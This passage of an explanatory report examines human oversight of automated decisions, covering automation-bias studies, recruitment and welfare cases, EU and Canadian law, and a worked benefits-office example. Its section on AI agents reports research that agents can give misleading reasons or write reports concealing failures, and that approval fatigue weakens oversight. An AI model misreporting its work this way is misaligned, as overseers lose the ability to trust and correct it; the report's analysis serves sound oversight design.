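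| Sums done by applicants the model recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than random choice, and having a model did not improve their results. Gaudeul and colleagues write that this is typical of the research, in which people with AI advice usually do no better than people without it, and worse than if they had simply followed the advice. The comparison probably makes the models look better than they are, because the team tested them on the same applicants whose data they had used for training.

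Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This fairly describes how often the professionals followed the advice, but the generic model still shifted their choices against Italians. A reviewer can evidently reject most of what is useful in a recommendation and adopt some of its bias. Asking reviewers how they work would not reveal this, because professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, and those with the generic model considered it as fair as the others considered theirs.

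The team had also worried that prejudiced people might use even a fair model to discriminate more precisely, by treating its grade as a baseline and adjusting from there. They found no sign of this. Professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had a fair model, a generic model or none. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, suggests that oversight may perpetuate discrimination, which goes further than the results strictly allow. The experiment had no treatment in which a model decided alone, so it shows that reviewers failed to remove bias, but not whether applicants would have fared better or worse without them.

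The results also call for caution because adding numbers for five minutes is very different from doing a job, and a table of six characteristics contains much less information than an application. The professionals received no feedback between choices, so they could not learn when to trust the model. Some of them might do better in their usual work, although they would also face more pressure to follow company policy there.

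People followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations using simulated AI that favored candidates of a particular race. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that, without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a biased system, they chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time. Participants who thought poorly of the AI still shifted their choices by almost 50 percentage points in some conditions with severe bias.

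The gap between 55% and 90% is too wide to support a single rate at which people follow AI. The two experiments differed in their materials, their participants and the strength of the bias. But in both, people who started with little or no bias against a group disadvantaged it after seeing biased advice.

### Recruiters at Jobindex

The evidence in favour of human oversight comes from more than two years of real recruitment work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and also a recruitment agency. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, software has started by showing them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can examine or skip before searching for themselves.

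Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. They divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men, so a ratio of 0.8 means that a woman's chance of being contacted was 80% of a man's. For comparison, they calculated what the ratio would have been if the software had contacted its own top candidates, in the same number for each vacancy as the recruiter did.

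| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who examined the recommendations, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – contacts from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| – contacts from their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

The recruiters who examined the recommendations produced the most balanced lists. Their choices from the software's list were more balanced than the list itself, and balance improved further when they then searched for themselves. Balance also increased at each stage of their work, from the CVs that appeared on their screens (0.734) to those they opened (0.783) and the people they contacted (0.854). Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny led to fairer choices. Candidates were no less likely to respond positively when the list was more balanced, so there was no obvious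 loss of quality.

Two features of the study limit what it can show about oversight. Recruiters chose which vacancies to use the recommendations for, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The ratio also compares contacts with the whole database. About 81% of the electricians in it are men, so a vacancy for an electrician lowers the ratio whoever chooses the candidates. If recruiters tended to skip the recommendations for such jobs, their unaided lists would look less balanced for that reason alone.

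The software's own picks suggest that this happened to some extent. Their ratio was 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters examined the list and roughly 0.68, weighted by number of vacancies, where recruiters skipped it. The recruiters cannot have caused this difference of about 0.03, which is most of the 0.041 gap between recruiters with and without recommendations. Kaya and Bogers report that gap as statistically significant, but they give it as 0.063, which does not match their own averages. The claim that the software made recruiters fairer is therefore weak.

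The evidence that recruiters improved on the software is much stronger, because it comes from comparing their choices with the software's for the same vacancies. In vacancies where recruiters examined the list, the ratio rose from 0.710 for the software's picks to 0.854 for the people they contacted.

The other feature is that Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, birth dates and gender from recruiters. A CV can still contain hints, but hiding these details gives recruiters less opportunity to discriminate against women. Jobindex trained the software on candidates' responses to earlier approaches, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that it may have learned old biases from the time when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, the study compares recruiters who couldn't see these details with software trained on data from when recruiters could. It is good evidence for combining review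 with masking, but weaker evidence about reviewers who can see everything.

The overall ratio also hides differences between occupations. Women were over-represented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87 job categories. In childcare, where 64% of the CVs belong to women, a woman's chance of being contacted was 73% of a man's. Kaya, who carried out the analysis, works for Jobindex. The company does not know whom employers eventually hired.

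### What might explain the difference

People and software can have different biases, so whether automated advice helps or harms depends partly on whether it is less biased than the person reviewing it. In field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, found that evaluators rated women lower than men, but that the gap closed when evaluators saw the applicants' AI scores. They calculate that the AI would have had to be substantially biased against women to produce less diversity than recruitment without it. In the Commission's experiment, people started with a slight preference for women, and the generic model shifted their choices toward men.

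Reviewers' options for dealing with bad advice probably matter as well. The radiologists had to put every image into a category with the suggestion in front of them, and the Commission's professionals had to choose one of two applicants. Jobindex recruiters could discard the whole list and search for better candidates, and their results were most balanced when they did. They also had months of practice and could see how the people they contacted responded. The balance of their lists improved over the 27 months when they used the recommendations, which may mean that they learned where the software was weak. No experiment has yet varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

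The studies also measure different things. The radiologists' answers were right or wrong, whereas Jobindex measured the balance between men and women, which can improve even if recruiters overlook the most suitable people of both sexes. Hiring decisions often have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to prove that a reviewer deferred too much to the software, and concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

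A benefits claim usually has a right answer, so the office could find out how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they introduce. Its current review process looks more like the experiments in which people did badly than like Jobindex. Reviewers see one recommendation at a time, have three minutes to accept or reject it, and rarely learn whether they were right. Unless the office has measured its reviewers' performance, it has no good reason to assume they catch even 30% of the errors.

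## Time, authority and incentives of reviewers

Between 2014 and 2019, staff in Polish job centres could overrule software that decided what help an unemployed person might get. Early ministry figures show they did so in 0.58% of cases. Some no doubt agreed with the software, but even staff who were critical of it were reluctant to contradict it. Automation bias explains only part of this. A reviewer may suspect an error and still let it pass because checking takes too long, overriding means extra work, or a manager might object.

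### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and work out what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power means that the person can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an objection that nobody considers.
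- Epistemic access means that the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control means that the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which they cannot do if they are exhausted or unable to concentrate.
- Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

A person must meet all four conditions, though how much power or knowledge is enough depends on the setting. Competence is not a separate condition because it helps a reviewer meet them. A skilled reviewer is more likely to understand the case and stay in control of the task.

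The EDPS adopts the list but calls the third condition "agency" and broadens it to include freedom to override the system without fear of the consequences. The broader meaning suits office work better, since an alert clerk may still be afraid to contradict the system.

Each condition has failed in practice. Ofqual's advisory group lacked causal power because it could not change how the regulator applied its grading algorithm. Reviewers also need to understand a score to have a good reason to follow or reject it. In the Basque Country, police and judges use EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner, but the EDPS reports that they often had too little training to interpret its scores and were unsure how to use them.

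The clearest failure of self-control comes from outside administrative work. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American accident investigators found that the distraction had impaired her ability to react in time, and that Uber's design had done too little to ensure she supervised the car. Some monitoring jobs are so dull, as Sterz and colleagues point out, that a normal person cannot help losing concentration, so whoever designs such a job has to expect lapses.

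### Robodebt and the pressure of targets

From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income people reported to Centrelink, the social security agency. When the two differed, the system often produced a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, which relies on a published teaching case, many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

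The EDPS considers that these employees had, at least in theory, the power and understanding to stop a wrong notice, and that the problem was their intentions. A clerk can care about claimants and still work to the target, even if the word "intentions" may sound like an accusation. Missing the target has consequences for the clerk, while a wrong notice harms the claimant. Appealing to the clerk's conscience will do little to change this while the target stays in place.

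*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), gives the example of a firm that assesses claims for insurers and instructs its staff not to favour policyholders too often. More time per file would help those policyholders very little, because even a careful reviewer would still be following that instruction.

### Profiling jobseekers in Poland

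The Polish software sorted unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined the help they could apply for. It put about a third of them in the third profile, and job centres had nothing to offer most of those people. The profile was based on the answers to 24 questions. The software took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. The counsellor could then accept the profile or change it.

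*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how little time counsellors had to interview unemployed people. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. Interviews that December lasted an average of 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. The following year, 69% of interviews took four minutes at most.

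Changing a profile also took more effort than accepting it, because the counsellor had to type a justification. The screen displayed a warning that the system recorded every change. A counsellor cited by the AP recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool told staff not to correct profiles, "because the Ministry will check it". According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, and staff had no clear guidelines on when to override.

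Since 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, not knowing how to make a change cannot be the main reason so few profiles were corrected. The 0.58% figure comes from the system's early period. Later research put the share of corrected profiles below 4%, which is still low for a tool that many job centres found unhelpful. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article from a group that studies automated decisions, reports that 44% of local job centres said profiling did not help their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

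The override rate nevertheless understates how much counsellors influenced the results. They decided how to word each question and which answer to tick. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, so they had to improvise. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people whom employers rejected because they had no address. Another approach was to make sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever their score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also found that staff worked around the software without openly correcting it.

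These workarounds involved human judgment, but they did not necessarily help the jobseeker. A homeless person whom a counsellor steered into the third profile lost access to most support. Jobseekers could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal against the profile. A correction in the system would at least have recorded a reason that someone could check.

AlgorithmWatch reports that Poland's Supreme Audit Office found single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents more likely to be placed in the third profile, so they had the most need of a counsellor willing to question the result. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled on a separate issue, finding that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool could use. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

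Poland's rule that reviewers must justify changing a profile made accepting it the easy choice. The rule seems sensible on its own, since a reviewer who changes a decision about someone's life should be able to say why. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may let an output stand if they doubt they can explain their objection well. An office could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances, although writing them would take time away from other cases.

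The AP recommends that organisations check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for mistakes, but acknowledges that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed, so more overrides are not always better.

### Spanish police and the 95% figure

VioGén is a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. As with approvals in the benefits office, a rate this high could result from either careful checking or rubber-stamping.

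The remaining 5% is equally hard to interpret. An officer who raises a rating that is too low may get a victim the protection she needs, while one who lowers a correct rating may leave her in danger. Both count as disagreement, so an auditor who doesn't know which ratings were wrong cannot tell whether the officers made the system safer.

The Polish figure is more informative only because there is other evidence about how counsellors worked. The short interviews, on-screen warning and instructions from managers suggest that many counsellors did not feel free to disagree. An auditor of VioGén would need similar evidence about police officers before drawing the same conclusion.

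### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in words the EDPS quotes.

Ordinary record-keeping can make a reviewer the scapegoat even if nobody intends it. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses an applicant, who then cannot pay the rent. The file shows which reviewer approved the refusal and when, but not that the reviewer had only three minutes because a manager had decided that was enough. An investigator who starts from the file will find the reviewer first and may not look any further.

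Sterz and colleagues set out conditions that can be used to judge whether such blame is fair. In their account, a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer who could not have seen the missing bank statements is therefore not responsible for failing to act on them. Under the same account, several people can be responsible for the same harm. Sterz and colleagues do not offer it as a legal test, and a court might well reach a different result.

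A reviewer can be partly at fault and still serve as a moral crumple zone. The driver in Tempe was watching television instead of the road, and most people would hold her at least partly responsible. But Uber had designed the system that relied on her attention. If an inquiry stopped at her behaviour, the company could put another driver in the same position and expect a better result.

Fear of blame also discourages overrides. Reviewers can point to the software if they follow a wrong recommendation, but have to defend the decision alone if they reject a correct one. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override because the recommendation could later prove correct. It advises organisations to examine how the work was designed when something goes wrong. If an operator misses a critical alert, for example, the organisation should ask why the system left the operator with so many alerts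 to manage, not why the operator failed to act.

### What 500 hours can buy

The benefits office has 500 reviewer hours a month for 10,000 applications, or three minutes for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, reviewing every application properly would take 2,500 hours, five times what the office has. Its present staff could properly check 2,000 applications, and could cover all 10,000 only by rushing each check.

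Paperwork makes the shortage of time worse. If an override requires ten minutes of writing, the reviewer loses enough time to review more than three other cases. A reviewer with a daily target therefore has a reason to avoid finding errors.

The office could instead spend all its hours on the 1,000 applications from people with unusual records, giving each one 30 minutes. The table compares the two arrangements, using invented assumptions for both. The first column uses the uneven results assumed earlier for a three-minute review. The second assumes that reviewers with 30 minutes catch 80% of the errors and still change 1% of the correct decisions to wrong ones.

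| | All 10,000, three minutes each | 1,000 unusual records, 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 150 | 120 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 95 | 9 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 445 | 389 |
| Error rate, unusual records | 16.9% | 3.9% |
| Error rate, all others | 3.1% | 3.9% |

The longer reviews catch fewer errors, yet the office ends the month with 56 fewer wrong decisions, mainly because reviewers have far fewer correct decisions to change by mistake. The two groups of applicants also end up with the same error rate. The total number of wrong decisions is lower than under the three-minute arrangement as long as reviewers catch at least 65 of the 150 errors among the unusual records.

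The 9,000 applicants with ordinary records, however, receive 350 wrong decisions instead of 276, and no person looks at their applications before the decisions take effect. Those decisions are solely automated, so in the EU the office needs a legal basis for them under Article 22. The office also needs a way to identify the unusual records.

The AP says the time needed for a meaningful review depends on the decision, so there is no standard number of minutes. It suggests timing reviewers on realistic cases before the system goes into use. If the office did this and found that a proper check takes 15 minutes, it would know that its present arrangement cannot work, however conscientious the reviewers are.

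Very short checks can also affect how reviewers feel about the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants with a background in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that AI had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. Only four groups of three took part, and their preferences do not show which method catches the most errors. But motivation helps keep reviewers attentive, so oversight that they find pointless is likely to get worse over time.

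### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. In a benefits office, an agent might open an application, request a bank record, compare the figures, draft a letter and send it. Many agents ask for approval at some steps, which seems to ensure that a person oversees the work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this kind of approval tends to wear users down. They must approve one request after another to keep the agent working, and they develop "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Agents also produce plans, messages and results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Users are often trying to get their own work done with the agent, so every careful check delays that work.

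Reading the agent's own account of its work is quicker, but not always safe. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. They also cite evidence that agents can give misleading reasons for their actions or write reports that conceal failures. Theirs is a position paper that reviews other people's research, much of it on programming, so it does not show how often a benefits officer would approve a harmful step. The concern is still plausible for benefits work, given how people behave with much simpler software.

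Approving every step an agent takes quickly becomes impractical. If an agent takes 40 steps for each of the 10,000 monthly applications, reviewers would have to approve 400,000 steps a month, and the office's 500 hours would allow 4.5 seconds for each. Even a reviewer who kept up might approve 40 reasonable-looking steps without considering whether the applicant should get the money.

The office could ask for approval only before steps that are hard to undo, such as sending a refusal or stopping a payment. Mitchell and colleagues favour deliberate pauses at strategic points like these. But if the office requires approval for every final decision, each reviewer again has only three minutes per application, and must now check the results of 40 steps in that time.

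If that is also too much, reviewers have to move from approving cases to supervising the process. They set limits on what the agent may do, watch for unusual patterns, examine a sample of its decisions and stop it when something looks wrong. This can be useful, but it does not ensure that a person considers each applicant's case, so the office could not use it to claim that the individual decisions fall outside Article 22.

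Unlike people who approve single cases, supervisors of this kind must be able to pause the agent and reverse a whole batch of decisions, and they need records that do not depend on the agent's description of its own work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and maintaining their skills in the underlying task. The benefits office might maintain those skills by having its reviewers decide some claims each week without the agent.

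The incentives also change, because overriding one refusal affects one applicant, while pausing the agent delays everyone's payments, including those of people whose claims it handled correctly. A supervisor who suspects a fault after seeing five strange refusals will hesitate to pause it if a false alarm could damage their career. Management therefore has to decide in advance how much evidence justifies a pause, and accept that some pauses will prove unnecessary.

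## Legal duties that pair human oversight with technical safeguards

A benefits office can satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person decide every case and still break the law, because other duties cover the design of the software and the conditions in which reviewers work. The GDPR already imposes some of these duties. The EU AI Act adds more detailed ones, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

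### What the GDPR asks of people and systems

Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, requires the controller to build safeguards into a process when planning it and while running it. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, usually the deployer. The safeguards must be technical and organisational, so masking an applicant's religion and training a reviewer can both count. By default, the system may use only the data it needs for each purpose.

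The measures must put the GDPR's principles into effect, including accuracy and fairness. In its 2020 guidelines on Article 25, the EDPB said that for automated decisions to be fair, the deployer should regularly check whether its algorithms work as intended and correct any bias it finds. The deployer should also involve qualified people who can uncover bias that the machine creates.

Article 25 allows the deployer to take cost and the state of the art into account, so the required level of protection is open to argument. The duty falls on the deployer even if it bought the software, and the GDPR's preamble only encourages software makers to consider data protection. A benefits office therefore has to secure what it needs, such as a log or a way to override decisions, in the purchase contract.

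Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people. An assessment is always required for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This rule is not limited to fully automated decisions, so an office cannot avoid the assessment by adding a reviewer. The assessment must describe the system, justify its use, and set out the risks to people and the measures against them, which can include human reviewers and software controls.

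The deployer must also seek the views of affected people or their representatives "where appropriate". Someone with three short jobs and a foreign birth certificate might notice a problem that the office's staff would miss. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the office must consult the data protection authority before starting. The office does not have to publish the assessment.

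Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, lists safeguards for decisions made by software alone. The system should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, include measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors, and protect against discriminatory effects. The affected person should be able to obtain human intervention, get an explanation and challenge the decision. A recital is not binding by itself, but in the SCHUFA case the Court of Justice relied on Recital 71 when it described the safeguards that a national law authorising automated decisions must contain. The benefits office would probably depend on such a law, so the recital is close to binding for its unreviewed decisions.

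Recital 71 would still protect only some applicants with unusual records. It lists grounds such as ethnic origin, religion and health. An applicant whose foreign documents the software misreads may be able to link the error to ethnic origin, but irregular income is not one of the listed grounds.

### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not they use personal data, but it does not cover simple software that only applies rules written by people, such as a formula that refuses everyone above an income limit. The Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, rate creditworthiness or screen job applicants.

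| Article | What it asks of people | What it asks of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Providers inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them | Reduce risks through design first, then control those that remain |
| 12, logging | No separate duty for reviewers | Record relevant events automatically |
| 14, human oversight | Reviewers can understand the system, interpret its outputs, override them and stop it | Include the tools and controls that make this possible |
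| 15, accuracy and robustness | No separate duty for reviewers | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and withstand errors and faults |
| 26, deployers' duties | Competent, trained reviewers with authority and support | Relevant and representative input data, and logs kept for at least six months |

Article 9, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires a provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through the design of the system, as far as is technically feasible. The provider must then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and any training they need. A provider that knows its software misreads foreign documents should therefore try to fix the software before telling reviewers to watch for the problem.

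The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official page with the current wording, gives human oversight a similar role, which is to prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The article specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

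Providers must also enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The Polish job centres support this criticism, since a warning about automation bias would hardly have helped counsellors who had five minutes for an interview and whose managers discouraged corrections.

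The deployer controls those conditions, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out its duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the "necessary support". It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may endanger people's health, safety or rights. Article 26 does not mention time. A regulator could reasonably treat time as part of the necessary support, but the article also lets deployers organise their own resources. The office could therefore argue that three minutes per application is lawful, though it would have trouble showing that that much time is enough.

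The European Commission's *Article 15* sets no minimum accuracy either. It requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A provider could truthfully declare 95% accuracy for the benefits software, even though it gets 15% of the unusual records wrong. Article 13 requires the instructions to include performance for specific groups "when appropriate". This might cover applicants with irregular income, but a provider could dispute whether they form a group.

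Article 15 also covers systems that continue to learn while in use, because their mistakes can become training data. If the software wrongly refuses people with foreign documents and then learns from those refusals, it may refuse such applicants more often. The provider must reduce this risk as far as possible. Reviewers who approve the wrong refusals would make the problem worse, since the software would learn from decisions that appear to have human support.

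Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public authorities and some private deployers to assess how high-risk AI systems could affect fundamental rights. They must identify the groups likely to be harmed and describe how human oversight will work. They can reuse relevant parts of their GDPR impact assessment.

### When the rules start

None of the AI Act duties in the table applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. It is separate from the proposal to amend Article 22 of the GDPR, which is still under negotiation.

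The rules will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Legislators delayed the rules mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

Systems already in use get more time. If the benefits office starts using its software before December 2027 and the design does not change significantly, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private lender in the same position has no final deadline. The preamble extends this treatment to later copies of the same model, so a lender could buy an unchanged scoring system in 2029 without having to meet the high-risk rules. This is a serious gap for applicants, because older software is not necessarily safer.

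Providers and deployers must already support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI sensibly. But the Omnibus weakened this duty too, so they no longer have to ensure any particular level of literacy.

### A draft standard for oversight

Technical standards are supposed to turn broad terms such as "effectively overseen" into requirements that a provider can test. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, presents the first such standard for the AI Act. The standard covers quality management, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives its application date as 14 October 2026.

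The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October. Its table of contents is more specific than Article 14, with sections on how quickly a person must react, overloaded reviewers, tests for automation bias and systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time. Another section limits the risk that a provider may leave for the deployer to manage. However, DIN describes the standard as primarily for organisations that put systems on the market or into service, so it may do little about staffing in the offices that use them.

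The final version of the oversight standard could arrive quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which a draft that passes its public enquiry can skip the formal vote. Comments then have to wait for the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, it might be published with a problem that a disability organisation had already found in the draft.

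### Why oversight cannot rescue a bad system

In a September 2025 resolution, the data protection authorities in the Global Privacy Assembly agreed that human oversight is not an adequate remedy for an AI system that is badly designed, misapplied or fundamentally flawed. Organisations can apply this principle without a standard. They should first decide whether AI is appropriate for the task, and then whether the chosen system will work there.

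For example, suppose the invented benefits office bought software that makes 1,000 errors a month instead of software that makes 500. If reviewers corrected 30% of the errors but wrongly overturned 1% of the correct decisions, there would still be 790 wrong decisions a month, more than the better software would make with no reviewers. To match the better software, the reviewers would have to correct 59% of the errors.

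The Jobindex recruiters are a partial exception. They improved on a list that favoured men, but they could also search for candidates themselves, unlike a reviewer who can only accept or reject an output.

The resolution also describes the conditions for meaningful oversight. Reviewers need a clear role, suitable expertise, enough time and freedom from fear of repercussions. Organisations should judge reviewers on their diligence, not on the outcome, and should themselves remain accountable for the decision. The system should present relevant information in a usable form, withhold personal data the reviewer does not need and, where appropriate, flag high-risk cases for human review before any action is taken.

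The resolution recommends that reviewers document their decisions, "particularly" when they reject the system's output. This helps an organisation find patterns in the errors, but it can also discourage reviewers from overriding the system, as in the Polish job centres.

The EDPS's May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* lists controls that EU institutions can use to assess themselves. The first of its two parts applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and includes training, plain-language explanations, confidence scores and an accessible way to appeal. The second is for operators who supervise a system and can intervene. These operators should have a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks while supervising, and authority to halt the whole system without reprisal. The interface should make overrides easy to reach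 and mask unnecessary sensitive data. The checklist also covers audits and tests of whether operators notice errors.

Not every item suits every organisation. The EDPS wants more than one person to independently check decisions with legal effects, such as those in disciplinary proceedings. Every decision in the benefits office has legal effects, and two 15-minute checks of each application would take 5,000 hours a month, ten times the time the office has.

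Under the checklist's strictest rule, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not go live until the organisation has dealt with the risks. The EDPS regards the need for such intervention as evidence of a design fault, but it gives no figure for "frequent". The benefits software needs correcting in one in 20 cases overall, but in about one in seven among applicants with unusual records. An office that looked only at the average could approve a system that is unfit for those applicants.

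Read literally, the rule would also apply to software that passes difficult cases to a person, a practice the EDPS itself recommends. The sensible reading limits it to systems whose wrong decisions will take effect unless somebody stops them. An office applying the rule should count the errors that need correcting, not the corrections reviewers make, because passive reviewers who override almost nothing would otherwise make a bad system look ready for use.

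### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board issued in 2019, adjusts human oversight and technical safeguards to the likely effect of a decision. It covers software that assists or replaces officials, including systems that follow fixed rules. Before using a system, a federal department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system on one of four levels.

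| Level | Likely effects | Human involvement | Outside check and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software may decide | None required |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Software may decide | Review by at least one expert |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision | Expert review and approval by the department's deputy head |
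| IV | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A person must make the final decision | Review by at least two experts and approval by the Treasury Board |

At every level, the department must test for unintended bias before launch, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision. It must also publish the assessment, which the GDPR does not require of deployers, so outsiders can see why the department thinks a system does or doesn't need human involvement.

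The Canadian approach makes it easier to concentrate reviewers where mistakes do lasting harm. But it assesses the system as a whole, even though effects can vary between applicants. A month's delay in a payment may be a nuisance for someone with savings but cause someone else to lose their home. If a department rates the system level II because most delays are easy to put right, software may decide both cases without human involvement.

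Promising safeguards in the questionnaire can also reduce the human involvement required of a department. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for measures to reduce risk, its impact score falls by 15%. A system that scores 55% can then drop from level III to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. This is reasonable if the measures work, but the department earns the points for having them, without having to show that they reduce errors.

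### Paperwork or protection

The GDPR's articles and the Canadian directive impose binding duties. A breach of Article 25 or 35 can cost a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. EU countries may exempt public authorities from these fines. The Canadian directive is an internal government rule that binds most federal departments. The AI Act's duty to support AI literacy also applies now, but its high-risk rules do not yet apply. Following the oversight standard will be voluntary. The Global Privacy Assembly resolved only to "promote" and "urge", and the United States Federal Trade Commission abstained. The EDPS states that its checklist is not a formal compliance test, though the law behind it binds the EU institutions.

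Critics object that even the binding duties produce more paperwork than protection. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests how this happens. It mainly advises small companies on missing records, including written reasons for classifying a system and documentation of human oversight. This is sound advice for a company that expects an inspection, but following it need not give reviewers any more time. The European Union itself justified the Omnibus partly by a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

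A British case shows that these duties can be enforced in court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, against South Wales Police over live facial recognition. The force said that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court held that the force still had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and that it had not done so. The court also found the force's impact assessment inadequate. The force's documents gave the court evidence to examine, but it took a lawsuit to expose the problem.

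The objection is therefore strongest against duties that a deployer can meet by describing its own arrangements in a document that nobody else reads. It is weaker where outsiders can check what the deployer says, as with a declared accuracy rate or a published assessment, or where a bad result has consequences, such as a duty to consult the authority. If the benefits office wrote in its impact assessment that "a reviewer approves every application", the statement would be true, but the authority would learn almost nothing from it. If the office also had to state that each reviewer has three minutes and that nobody has measured how many errors they catch, the authority would have good reason to intervene.

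## Deciding which cases go to a person

The benefits office does not have enough reviewer hours to check all 10,000 applications properly, so it has to choose which ones a person sees. The software can select cases for review before any decision takes effect. This depends on its ability to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, which may be worst for people with unusual records.

### Scope limits and halts

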